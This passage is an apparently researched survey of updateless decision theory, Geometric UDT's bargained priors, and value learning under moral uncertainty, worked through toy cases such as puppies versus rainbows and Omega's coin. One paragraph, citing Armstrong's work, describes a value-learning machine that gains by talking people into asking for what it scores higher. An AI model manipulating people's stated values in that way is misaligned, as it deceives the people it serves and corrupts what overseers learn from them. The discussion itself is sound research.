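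Ngo did not mind giving way to worlds in which one cares about things that are easy to achieve. Suppose lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another. In the lollipop world, a lollipop-maximiser asks a paperclip-maximiser for all its resources. Before it knew which world it was in, the lollipop-maximiser had committed to giving all its own resources to paperclip-maximisers in the paperclip world, provided that they would do the same for it in the lollipop world. Ngo noted that under UDT the paperclip-maximiser should hand over its resources, and thought this was basically the same as giving way to worlds in which one cares about easy things.

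Accepting a loss in one world can be sensible if the gain in the other is larger. Suppose each agent's resources make ten of whatever is easy or one of whatever is hard, and the two worlds are equally likely. Without the deal, the paperclip-maximiser expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 paperclips. With the deal, it gets none in the lollipop world but twenty in the paperclip world, for an average of ten. The lollipop-maximiser gains just as much.

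Soto agreed that an agent that cares only about expected value should accept every such deal, but took this as a sign that the theory was missing something. People would not spend all they have, or create a great deal of suffering, just because someone in a world where 1 + 1 = 3 offered good terms. Ngo agreed that it would be absurd to hand everything to a pain-maximiser because pain is easier to produce than pleasure, but thought an agent could accept some of these deals without having to accept them all.

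Soto answered that only the agent's beliefs protect it here. If it has the relevant credences and maximises expected value, it must pay. Saying that a sensible agent would never have such credences just moves the problem to how it forms them. This is a serious worry for anyone who acts on an honest prior, since high enough stakes can make up for a tiny credence, as they do in Lizard World.

Ngo's example is also easier to accept than the puppies case, because each agent benefits from the deal in one of the worlds. Both the paperclip-maximiser and the lollipop-maximiser are better off with the deal, judged by the even odds they started from, and they would also have reached it by bargaining. In Demski's case, rainbows are easier to make than puppies in both worlds, so the puppy hypothesis loses out in the puppy world and gains nothing in the rainbow world.

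## The case for a prior reached by bargaining

If the hypotheses in the puppies case had to agree on a policy, they would rule out making rainbows in both worlds, because it scores 200 if humans value rainbows but nothing if they value puppies. An honest prior allows that policy because it only averages the two scores. Demski's alternative is to find a policy that every hypothesis could accept, then use whatever weights would justify it.

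### The sketch of 2024

The idea grew out of *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay that Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who signs as SMK published on LessWrong in July 2023. They worried that an agent might commit to a policy and later think of a possibility that would have led it to choose a different one. The agent they propose revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility and judges its old plan by the revised prior.

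In an August 2024 essay, Demski borrowed the name and added another way for the weights to change, crediting the researcher Scott Garrabrant as well as Diffractor. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and lets them bargain over a policy. Some fixed set of weights will justify the policy they reach, but those weights depend on the bargain, so the agent might not treat even a fair coin as 50–50.

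In an example from a footnote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega makes its offer five times, always about the same coin toss, to an agent that starts with $500. Each payment costs the agent $100 if the coin landed tails and would have brought it $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. The agent picks the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases.

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
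|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

So it pays twice and then stops. An honest updateless agent would pay all five times, because at even odds the deal is as good the fifth time as the first. As a commenter suggested, a single offer with higher stakes would have the same effect as the repeated offers, because the product depends only on the totals.

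Another commenter thought that an agent must either update or stay bound by its prior forever. Demski answered that an agent could accept only some of Omega's offers, which would get it part of the gain without sacrificing too much in any one case. The commenter replied that this merely splits the offers into two groups, with the agent updating for one and staying bound by its prior for the other. That is true of each offer on its own, but a limit on the total loss is still worth having.

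The example sets the disagreement point at $0 in both cases, but an agent that turns Omega away keeps its $500. With a disagreement point of $500 there would be no deal, just as there was none over a single offer. Demski called the analysis hand-wavy and listed finding a sensible version of bargaining-based UDT as an open problem.

### How Geometric UDT chooses a policy

In the comments on the 2024 essay, Demski explained the problem with updateless learning to cousin_it. Demski credited cousin_it with the harmless version of the puppies case and added the nosy version. The November 2025 proposal treats the nosy version as a bargaining problem and specifies where the fallback comes from.

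The agent starts by dividing its prior into hypotheses. For each hypothesis i and each policy π, it works out Eᵢ(π), the expected utility of π if hypothesis i is true. It then finds the policy that an updateful agent would follow, which serves as the disagreement point. Call this policy b. Finally, it chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over b:

[E₁(π) − E₁(b)] × [E₂(π) − E₂(b)] × …

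with one bracket for each hypothesis. The agent's honest credences affect the result through b. The more probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, the more an updateful agent does for it, and the better its fallback.

*Geometric UDT* also offers a variant that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability, so that the result depends less on how the agent divides up its prior. Changing the units of utility can make any gain larger or smaller than 1 without altering the ranking of policies, so gains below 1 don't make this variant favour improbable hypotheses, as a commenter feared they would.

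The same commenter noticed that the formula doesn't rule out two losses, which multiply to a positive number. In version 1 of the puppies case, where neither hypothesis is nosy, the updateful policy scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Giving the people in each world the thing they don't value scores zero under both. The "gains" are −100 and −90, their product is 9,000, and no other policy has a product above zero. Read literally, the formula selects the worst possible policy. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) uses the standard definition, which excludes such a policy because it falls below the disagreement point. With that restriction, the machine in version 1 learns, as it should.

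### From a policy to a prior

So far the bargaining has produced a policy but not a prior. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics that Demski explained in the 2018 post *Complete Class*, links the two. When there are finitely many possibilities and acts, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility under some prior.

The proof for two hypotheses can be drawn on a graph. Each policy is a point, with its score under the first hypothesis on the horizontal axis and its score under the second on the vertical axis. The agent can choose between policies at random, so it can also reach every point on the straight line between any two of them. The set of achievable points therefore has no dents or holes.

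If an agent can't randomise, an option can be Pareto-optimal even though no prior makes it the best choice. *Complete Class* gives an example of such an option, (2, 2), where the numbers are its worth under two hypotheses. The alternatives are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither beats (2, 2) under both hypotheses, so (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal among the three. But if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the alternatives, it can expect (5.5, 5.5), so (2, 2) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

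Now take a point that really is Pareto-optimal, so that nothing achievable lies above and to the right of it. Because the set has no dents, we can draw a straight line through the point with the whole set on or below it. This is called a supporting line. Its equation has the form

w₁x + w₂y = c,

where w₁ and w₂ are not negative and we can scale them to add up to 1. Every achievable point satisfies w₁x + w₂y ≤ c, and the chosen point reaches c. It therefore has the highest weighted score, which is the same as the highest expected utility for an agent whose prior is w₁ and w₂. For a policy that came out of a fair bargain, those two numbers are the bargained prior.

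The theorem guarantees that such weights exist, but not that they are fair. *Complete Class* replaces the hypotheses with people, and the same proof shows that any Pareto-optimal group decision maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, a result close to the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Demski accepted there that the theorem only requires some weight on each person, and that any reason to favour equal weights has to come from further considerations. In Geometric UDT, the fairness comes from the Nash rule.

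The agent also has to finish the bargain before it can read off the weights, so it can't start with its bargained prior and use it to decide what to do. If its options change, the weights may change too, even if the hypotheses and their utilities stay the same.

### A tie between learning and rainbows

In the nosy version of the puppies case, making rainbows in both worlds scores (200, 0), where the first number is the score under the rainbow hypothesis and the second is the score under the puppy hypothesis. Making puppies in both worlds scores (0, 180). An updateful machine gives the people in each world what they value, so the disagreement point is its score of (100, 90).

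These three points lie on a straight line, and nothing achievable lies above it, so the updateful policy is already Pareto-optimal and no trade between the hypotheses would benefit both. Because this line is the supporting line, the policies tie under the bargained prior. That prior puts 9/19 on rainbows and 10/19, or about 52.6%, on puppies, and all four policies score about 94.7 under it.

This prior alone gives the machine no reason to learn, so the terms of the bargain have to break the tie. They rule out both rainbows everywhere and puppies everywhere, because the first takes the puppy hypothesis from 90 to zero and the second does the same to the rainbow hypothesis.

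Even this leaves the machine with more than one option. Giving the people in each world the opposite of what they value also scores (100, 90), as does tossing a coin between the two policies that ignore the evidence. Like learning, these options leave both gains at zero, so the machine learns only because that is its default when there is no deal. The bargain does keep the puppy world from getting rainbows, but an ordinary updateful machine would too.

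The exact tie depends on both hypotheses counting the other world fully. If they count it at 95% instead, rainbows everywhere scores (195, 0), puppies everywhere scores (0, 175.5), and learning still scores (100, 90), which now lies above the line between them. Learning is then strictly the best policy for any weight on rainbows between about 46.1% and 48.6%, so a bargained prior can lead to learning without a tie-break. The honest prior of 50% still recommends rainbows everywhere.

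### Three agents, three policies

The bargain can improve on updating only if there are gains from trade between the hypotheses. Suppose each world is better suited to making what is valuable under the other hypothesis. The machine can make 50 rainbows or 150 puppies in the rainbow world, and 150 rainbows or 50 puppies in the puppy world. A rainbow is worth 4 under the rainbow hypothesis, and a puppy is worth 1 under the puppy hypothesis. Both hypotheses are fully nosy, and the builders think them equally likely.

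| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 800 | 0 | 400 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Rainbows in the rainbow world, puppies in the puppy world | 200 | 50 | 125 |
| Puppies in the rainbow world, rainbows in the puppy world | 600 | 150 | 375 |

The honest updateless machine makes rainbows in both worlds, for an average of 400. The updateful machine makes what the people around it value and scores (200, 50). With those scores as the starting point, bargaining selects the policy in the bottom row, where the gains are 400 and 100 and their product is 40,000. Mixing in some chance of either policy that makes the same thing in both worlds would lower the product.

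The trade resembles Ngo's deal between the lollipop-maximiser and the paperclip-maximiser. Under each hypothesis, the trade loses 50 units of value in that hypothesis's own world and gains 150 in the other. Whichever hypothesis is true, the score is three times what updating would have achieved. By the builders' honest credences, the bargain's expected score is 25 units below that of the best policy, while updating's is 275 below.

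The bargained policy sits at a corner of the achievable set, so many supporting lines pass through it. It beats rainbows everywhere when

600w + 150(1 − w) > 800w,

that is, when the weight on rainbows is below 3/7. A similar calculation shows that it beats puppies everywhere when the weight is above 1/13. At either limit it ties. The honest weight of 1/2 is only a little too high. If the builders had thought rainbows 40% likely, an honest machine would have chosen the same policy as the bargain.

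### The formula for the weights

When the frontier, the edge of the achievable set where the Pareto-optimal points lie, is a smooth curve, there is only one supporting line at each point, and a short calculation gives its weights. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains at the bargained point. A tiny step along the frontier changes them by d₁ and d₂, one up and the other down, and changes their product by

g₂d₁ + g₁d₂.

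At the maximum this must be zero, since otherwise a step one way or the other would raise the product. Dividing by g₁g₂ gives

d₁/g₁ + d₂/g₂ = 0.

The same tiny step runs along the supporting line, where the weighted score stays constant, so w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = 0. The two equations agree when each hypothesis's weight wᵢ is proportional to 1/gᵢ, where gᵢ is its gain. In the variant with powers, the weight is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability divided by its gain.

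The rule also selects one of the many supporting lines at a corner. In the three-policy case, the gains of 400 and 100 give weights in the ratio 1/400 to 1/100, so rainbows get 1/5 and puppies 4/5. With these weights, the bargained policy scores 240, rainbows everywhere and puppies everywhere score 160 each, and updating scores 80.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, proves that this always works when the agent can randomise and everyone can gain at once. The proof uses units in which each party gains 1 from the bargain. If some other policy had an average gain above 1, mixing in a small chance of that policy would raise the average logarithm of the gains, because near 1 the logarithm of a number rises at the same rate as the number itself. The product of the gains would then rise too, but the bargain already has the highest product. So no policy has a higher average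 in these units, and using them amounts to weighting each party's gain in the original units by 1 over its gain from the bargain.

No policy can give everyone more than 1, because the average would then exceed 1, so the bargain is also the best policy for whoever does worst. Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi with first showing, in 1959, that there are units in which the largest total, the most equal division and the Nash solution coincide. In the three-policy case, the unit is 400 for the rainbow hypothesis and 100 for the puppy hypothesis. The bargain gives each hypothesis 1, while the policy of rainbows everywhere gives the rainbow hypothesis 1.5 and the puppy hypothesis −0.5.

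The prior is fair in the sense that its weight of 4/5 on puppies makes up for the rainbow hypothesis counting each rainbow as 4. The weight doesn't mean that the puppy hypothesis is four times as probable. If the rainbow hypothesis counted each rainbow as 1, both gains would be 100, the bargained weights would be equal, and the honest 50–50 machine would choose the bargained policy without any bargain. The weight on a hypothesis and the scale of its utilities affect the agent's choice only through their product, so correcting either one has the same effect.

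The fair coin in the 2024 sketch shows how much a bargained weight can differ from a credence. With each payment, the agent gives up $100 if the coin lands tails in return for $10,000 if it lands heads. An agent maximising expected wealth pays all five times if its weight on heads is above 1/101, and never pays if the weight is below 1/101. It can stop after two payments only if the weight is exactly 1/101, which means treating a coin it knows to be fair as if it had about a 1% chance of landing heads. As in the nosy puppies case, all the options then tie, so something other than the prior has to decide between them.

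### Demski's reasons for bargaining

Demski's main reason for bargaining is that whichever hypothesis is true, it scores at least as well as it would have if humans had built an updateful machine. *Geometric UDT* applies the same reasoning to uncertainty about the correct prior. In the 2024 essay, the builders have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and a machine that acts on an even mixture of them would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. If the machine instead acted on a bargain between the two, the expected value under each candidate would be at least as high as with a machine that found out which was right and acted on it.

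A simpler machine that just updates would also meet this standard, but Demski prefers the bargain because updating can miss available gains. In the three-policy case, the updateful machine's policy yields (200, 50), which is worse than (600, 150) under any weights, so no prior would lead an updateless agent to choose it. The bargained policy still maximises expected utility under some prior, and Demski contrasts it on this point with Garrabrant's own theory of geometric rationality. With the bargain, people can make a superintelligent machine updateless and still protect the hypothesis that turns out to be true.

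The bargain also keeps nosy hypotheses, one of which may be true, while limiting what they can take from the others.

The bargain, though, protects each hypothesis's total score, which can be high even when the actual world contains nothing that its people value. In the three-policy case, the bargaining machine makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world. If humans value rainbows, they will live among 150 puppies and no rainbows, and the 150 rainbows that are supposed to make up for this are in a world that isn't real. If humans value puppies, they get rainbows, as they would have from the honest machine. Someone living in either world could make the same complaint about the bargain that Demski made about the honest prior, that it can ignore the correct values in the face of overwhelming evidence.

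Fully nosy people would have no such complaint, because they would value the other world's rainbows or puppies as much as their own. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the machine estimates people's nosiness. Suppose that, under both hypotheses, people value what is made in the other world n times as much as what is made in their own. The trade then scores (600n, 150n), compared with (200, 50) for updating, so it is better under both hypotheses only if n is above 1/3. Below that, the bargain leaves the updateful policy in place. But if the machine thinks n is 1 and people actually care only about their own world, the trade reduces their score from 200 or 50 to zero. An updateful machine with the same mistaken belief would still have made what the people around it valued.

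The 2024 essay also asked whether a fair prior could mostly ignore Lizard World, on the grounds that its inhabitants are too greedy. It can ignore some of them, such as lizards who offer a huge reward to anyone who would burn their savings on Earth. An updateless agent with an honest prior burns its savings if the reward is large enough. Under Geometric UDT, the agent keeps its savings however large the reward is, because an updateful agent on Earth would keep them, and the bargain can't leave the Earth hypothesis worse off than that.

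In Demski's own Lizard World example, however, the lizards reward updateful behaviour, which is also the disagreement point. The Lizard World hypothesis therefore gets its full reward if the agent refuses to pay Omega. Paying would be worth $4,950 to the Earth hypothesis, but the Lizard World hypothesis would lose its reward, and Earth has nothing to offer it in return. So the agent refuses, even if Lizard World has a probability of one in a million and the reward is $1. At that probability, an updateless agent using its honest prior would pay Omega unless the reward exceeded about $5 billion. The rule that stops the rainbow hypothesis from taking over the puppy world also lets any hypothesis, however improbable, veto a departure from updating.

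## The case for learning the values instead of fixing weights in advance

The builders could calculate an honest prior or a bargained prior before switching the machine on. On a third view, neither should decide what the machine does once it has learned what people value.

The simplest way to act on this view is to update. After three seconds in the puppy world, an updateful machine has no credence left in the rainbow hypothesis, so it makes puppies, even if its builders thought the puppy hypothesis only 1% likely, or even if a universe of rainbows would be worth 1,000 instead of 100. With weaker evidence, the prior and the scale of the utilities would still matter, but less as evidence accumulated.

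### Evidence about values

Updating a prior over values only helps if there is something to find out about them. A LessWrong essay, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, argues that human brains model the world as though it contained something called "our values", and learn about it as they learn about anything else. A commenter objected that someone who tries escamoles (edible ant larvae) for the first time learns what escamoles are like, not what their own values are, and that someone who stops valuing a thing has changed their values rather than discovered them. This objection matters less for a machine than for a person examining their own values, because the machine can still find out what the people around it value now.

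Another difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit different values. In a 2018 paper summarised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that a machine can't separate a person's values from their biases by observation alone. It also needs assumptions about how values lead to behaviour. People who keep making puppies may value puppies, or they may value rainbows and be very bad at getting them. If both explanations predict the same behaviour, observing it doesn't change the relative odds the prior gave them. Demski's example avoids the problem by assuming that three seconds of observation are enough.

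### Preferences about one's own world

A commenter under *Geometric UDT* thought the trouble came from the machine's instructions rather than its builders' uncertainty about human values. In the commenter's view, the machine has a prior over the values it will find in its data, and it goes wrong because its builders told it to "globally maximize" whatever pattern it finds. The commenter's "cheap fix" is to tell it to maximise locally, so that its goal is to match its output to the pattern it actually observes. In the formula for the weights, this sets n, the weight on other worlds, to zero. The machine can then stay updateless and still make puppies in the puppy world.

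A theorem about machines with several owners shows why this works beyond the example of puppies and rainbows. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied two parties who build a machine together but disagree about what is good and what is likely to happen. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour.

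An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

The bet gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. A robot that keeps the same weights after seeing the colour can't carry it out. If Alice's share of the weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r and splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all only if r is at least 2/3. Bob gets it all only if r is at most 1/3. No single r meets both conditions, so the robot has to shift its weights when it sees the colour.

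Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ for which every choice maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(act) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(act).

Here P₁(observations) is the probability that the first party's beliefs assigned to everything the robot has observed, given its actions so far. E₁(act) is the utility that party now expects from the act. The second party's terms are defined the same way. Since the value of an act depends on what the robot will do later, the calculation starts with the last choice and works backwards. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total and gets the cake.

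Value hypotheses can take the place of Alice and Bob because they predict different behavior. People who value puppies, for example, act differently from people who value rainbows. With this substitution, the rule gives the same weights as the earlier formula with n set to zero. The rule covers every Pareto-optimal policy, including one reached by bargaining. So if each hypothesis's values concern only the worlds where that hypothesis is true, a machine learns with either an honest or a bargained prior, as long as the true hypothesis starts with some weight. Suppose a bargain makes the odds on a hypothesis four times too high. Evidence as strong as five red draws from the urn changes the odds by a factor of 1,024, more than enough to correct the error.

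The proof relies on the standard result that a machine's best act after one series of observations doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different series. Nosy hypotheses and Omega both break this condition. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) listed machines that others can copy or simulate among the unsolved cases, and knew of no equivalent result for them.

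Giving the machine only local preferences is a limited fix. Even a machine that counts only puppies in its own world has to take the rainbow world into account if Omega creates or destroys those puppies depending on what the machine does in the rainbow world. And if people do care about other worlds, the builders would be deliberately leaving out part of what they value because it was inconvenient to include.

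### Leaving nosy hypotheses out

The builders could instead give every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero. The best argument for this is cousin_it's reply to Diffractor, which replaced Zeus with HAL, the computer that can malfunction. The reply implies that many convictions only look nosy. Suppose someone who opposes slavery had instead grown up approving of it. If their upbringing would have misled them, as a faulty report from HAL would, then slavery is wrong in both worlds and an ordinary hypothesis can represent their view. Their view is nosy only if a change in what people approve of also changes which values are correct.

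That leaves fewer nosy hypotheses to exclude, but probably some, since Diffractor's example of the universe that favours torture still counts as one. An agent also can't undo the exclusion, because no amount of evidence raises a credence of zero. If people turn out to have nosy values, the agent will never learn that they do.

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski considers a milder option, which keeps UDT but limits how strongly the prior can tie one possible world to another. An imagined critic objects that anyone who proposes this must explain why reality has the same limit, or else they are advising people to be delusional. Demski grants for now that reality has no such limit, but gives two reasons to study the assumption anyway. First, learning theorists already assume that the world contains no deadly traps, because exploring might not be rational if it could contain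 them. Second, an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many of these ties at a time, so some version of the limit may apply to it automatically.

### Following a trusted process

The commenter who defended making rainbows in both worlds mentioned a "good process", which offers another way to learn. On that view, people expect to learn through the process whether they value puppies or rainbows, instead of spreading their credence over candidate answers and maximising the average. A properly built machine would, on the same view, just follow the process.

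Such a machine could also arrive at an answer that nobody had listed. If people decided after long discussion that they wanted gardens, a machine that carried out the results of the discussion could learn this, but one with only two hypotheses could not. The process can be simple. Demski counts even trusting whatever people say they want as a way of learning values.

A machine that learns its values may have a reason to manipulate what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this danger. Suppose the machine's score depends on what people end up asking for. It gets 100 if they ask for rainbows and 90 if they ask for puppies, so it gains 10 by talking puppy-lovers into asking for rainbows. Armstrong describes an indifferent agent that gains nothing by blocking or encouraging a change in its values. Local preferences also create a motive for manipulation if the machine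 can alter the pattern it is supposed to match. A machine has no such motive if it scores outcomes by a fact about human values that it cannot alter, because changing what people say would not change that fact.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a reason to expect reflection to be worthwhile. They model reflection as splitting an option into more specific ones. Suppose the trustee is considering a gift to the library. If she thought about it, she would separate a gift for books from a gift for the building. She expects one to be worth 70 and the other 30 but can't yet tell which, so she now values the gift at the average, 50. After reflection she can choose the better one and get 70. In general, the expected value of the best of several options is higher than their average value, unless they are sure to be equally good.

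The theorem states that reflecting on one of the best available options always has positive expected value, given four assumptions:

- The agent's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflection.
- The agent is truly uncertain how the more specific options will compare, and the chance of an exact tie is zero.
- Deciding to reflect is not itself evidence about anything.
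- Reflection is free.

London and Mohseni also consider reflection in which every step involves a fixed loss. If each step brings a smaller gain than the one before, the agent should continue until the next step's gain would be smaller than that loss.

The first assumption is the most likely to fail when a machine learns human values. People who expect a persuasive machine to lead their reflection astray would not accept their later valuations as a guide. The theorem also applies to values that become more precise, not to values that an experience replaces with different ones. And it doesn't show that a machine should update, since a machine with a fixed prior can also split its options.

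Reflection can remove the conflict. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. They extend the result to Nash bargaining, where both parties can expect to gain if they value the parts of the resource differently. If rainbows need only the sky and puppies only the ground, the machine can fill each world with both. In the nosy version, this scores 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 180 under the puppy hypothesis, so it is the best choice under every prior.

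### Revising the prior

The methods so far assume that the machine either starts with the right list of hypotheses or can leave the list to a process. In their 2023 essay on LessWrong, Macé, Clifton and Sylvester Kollin (who signs as SMK) ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility missing from its prior.

Their example is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly and moves first. If Alice is sure to dare, a normal opponent swerves and she scores 0. If she would swerve on seeing the opponent dare, the opponent dares and she scores −1. If both dare, they crash and she scores −10. Alice therefore commits to daring. Then she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents are crazy and dare whatever she does.

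A closed-minded agent would stick to its plan and crash. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of the new possibility, then switches to the best policy under that prior. If the revised prior gives probability p to a crazy opponent, always daring scores −10p and swerving when the opponent dares scores −1. If Alice settles on a p of 50%, always daring scores −5, so she swerves.

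This is different from updating, because the open-minded agent changes its prior when it thinks of something new but not in response to what it observes. If Alice settles on a p of 5%, always daring scores −0.5, so she dares even though a crash now looks certain, whereas an updateful agent would swerve.

An opponent can exploit this kind of openness. If seeing a dare would lead Alice to a p above 10%, a normal opponent who predicts this will dare in order to put the idea in her head, and she will swerve and get −1 instead of 0. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid such exploitation. They prefer following the best policy.

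Open-mindedness about new possibilities doesn't change the outcome in the puppies case, because the machine considered both hypotheses from the start. It makes rainbows in the puppy world because of the weights it gave them. But an agent may also revise its prior when it finds better principles for setting one. A co-author of the original idea made this point in a comment under Demski's essay and called it "philosophy". Demski relies on a similar idea, that people are still working out which prior they endorse and so should not bind themselves to their current one. The 2023 essay leaves open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values.

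### Two conditions for learning

Demski also tried to state what it would mean for an agent to learn eventually without giving up all the advantages of an updateless one. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior would become if the agent updated on everything it observed up to time n. There are two conditions:

- *Eventual Learning*: at each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.
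- *Learning-UDT*: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning can lag behind its observations, but it eventually takes all of them into account. Suppose it lags by ten days. If Omega tosses a new coin today and asks for $100, the agent still acts as if heads and tails were equally likely, and pays. If Omega kept asking for money over the same coin toss, the agent would stop paying after ten days. In the nosy puppies case, a machine in the puppy world would make rainbows for ten days and puppies from then on.

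Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy because the original prior, P₀, is one of the priors that the agent must eventually agree with. In the nosy puppies case, P₀ recommends rainbows in the puppy world, but every later prior recommends puppies. No act agrees with both, so no agent with that prior can satisfy the condition. Without nosy hypotheses, all the priors recommend puppies. The condition therefore tests the prior, and Demski left open whether a prior broad enough for an agent to learn from can pass.

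Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and it has an awkward consequence. During the first ten days, the machine judges everything by P₀, under which rainbows in both worlds score 100 and learning scores about 95. It would therefore accept some loss to stop itself from switching to puppies on the tenth day. The theorem of Demski and colleagues that an agent has no reason to modify itself doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that choose a whole policy once, from one prior.

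### What learning gives up

Updating can also do worse than the bargained trade whichever hypothesis is true. When each world is better suited to making what is valuable under the other hypothesis, updating scores only a third as much as the trade under either one.

Soto argues that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Information helps an agent act well in the world it is actually in. Ignoring information lets it keep agreements with the versions of itself in other possible worlds, and stops others from steering it the way Alice's opponent steered her. An agent can't collect all the information first and then decide which parts to ignore, because that decision would depend on the information too. So for any single decision, it must give up one of these benefits.

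Demski's suggestion that an agent accept only some of Omega's offers did not satisfy a commenter who made the same argument. The commenter thought no general theory would resolve the conflict, and wanted researchers to study which kinds of information people can safely learn from in the actual world. Demski replied that the suggestion was mainly about repeated decisions, but that an agent could also divide a single decision by randomly choosing whether to update. Demski still expected general results to be useful, as Newton's theory of gravity is, even if they rest on simplified assumptions.

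A machine that fills the universe can easily divide it, so it has more than one decision to make. It could use one half to make what the people around it value and the other half to carry out the trade. Under either hypothesis, this scores twice as much as updating, and people would still have some of what they value in their own world.

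## The case for honest credences and a fair decision rule

The trustee can split the founder's $100 between the library and the hospital without pretending that they are equally likely. She can keep her honest credences of 0.6 and 0.4, report them to anyone who asks, and make the split fair by using a decision rule that selects a compromise instead of the option with the highest average.

### Credences as bargaining power

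*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) works out such a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The most popular advice for them is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is according to a given theory, and the agent averages these scores across theories, weighting each by its credence in that theory. The trustee did the same kind of calculation when she found that the library should get everything.

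Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead treat the theories as parties to a bargain, with the agent's credence in each theory as its bargaining power. Let uᵢ(a) be the choiceworthiness of option a under theory i, dᵢ the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point, and pᵢ the credence. Among the options that no theory ranks below the disagreement point, the agent picks the one that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

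Demski's variant with powers has the same form. If the agent replaces a theory in which it has credence 0.6 with two identical copies at 0.3 each, the two copies' factors multiply to give the original factor, so the result stays the same.

Taking the logarithm of the whole expression doesn't change which option comes first, and it turns the product into a sum:

p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂) + …

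So the agent still uses its honest credences as weights, but it averages the logarithms of the gains instead of the gains themselves. A logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so taking the hospital's last dollar lowers the average more than giving the library an extra dollar raises it.

If neither cause gets anything when the talks fail, the trustee maximises x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4. The maximum is at x = 60, so she gives the library $60 and the hospital $40. Without the exponents, the bargain gave an even split whatever she believed. By her own credences, the 60–40 split has an expected value of 52 units, eight fewer than giving the library everything.

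Unlike an agent that acts on a bargained prior, an agent that follows a fair decision rule keeps using its own credences, because they help settle every bargain it makes.

### Where the rule departs from the average

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test the rule on James, who is dividing a charitable budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare but doesn't know how to weigh animal suffering against human poverty. If every dollar does as much good as the one before, maximising expected choiceworthiness sends the whole budget to one cause, unless the two are tied. The bargain divides it in proportion to his credences, if the disagreement point is the worst available outcome under each theory. Many people in James's position feel strongly drawn to a split, which seems to favour bargaining.

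But the formula counts only each theory's expected score. On the library hypothesis, a 60% chance that the library gets all $100 scores 60, the same as a certain $60. So the trustee's rule gives the same score to splitting the money and to tossing a weighted coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves adds that people also want to hedge when they are unsure about facts, where the bargain gives them no reason to. If extra money for a cause does less and less good, maximising expected choiceworthiness can recommend splitting under both moral and factual uncertainty.

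The rule does worse when there are only two options. Greaves considers someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. If this person maximised expected choiceworthiness, they would probably not eat it, because the possible wrong is so much greater than the possible benefit. Under the bargain, with nothing to trade, they would eat it with 90% probability. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, suggest that an agent could avoid such lotteries by taking the most probable option. But this person would then eat meat every time, however serious the possible wrong.

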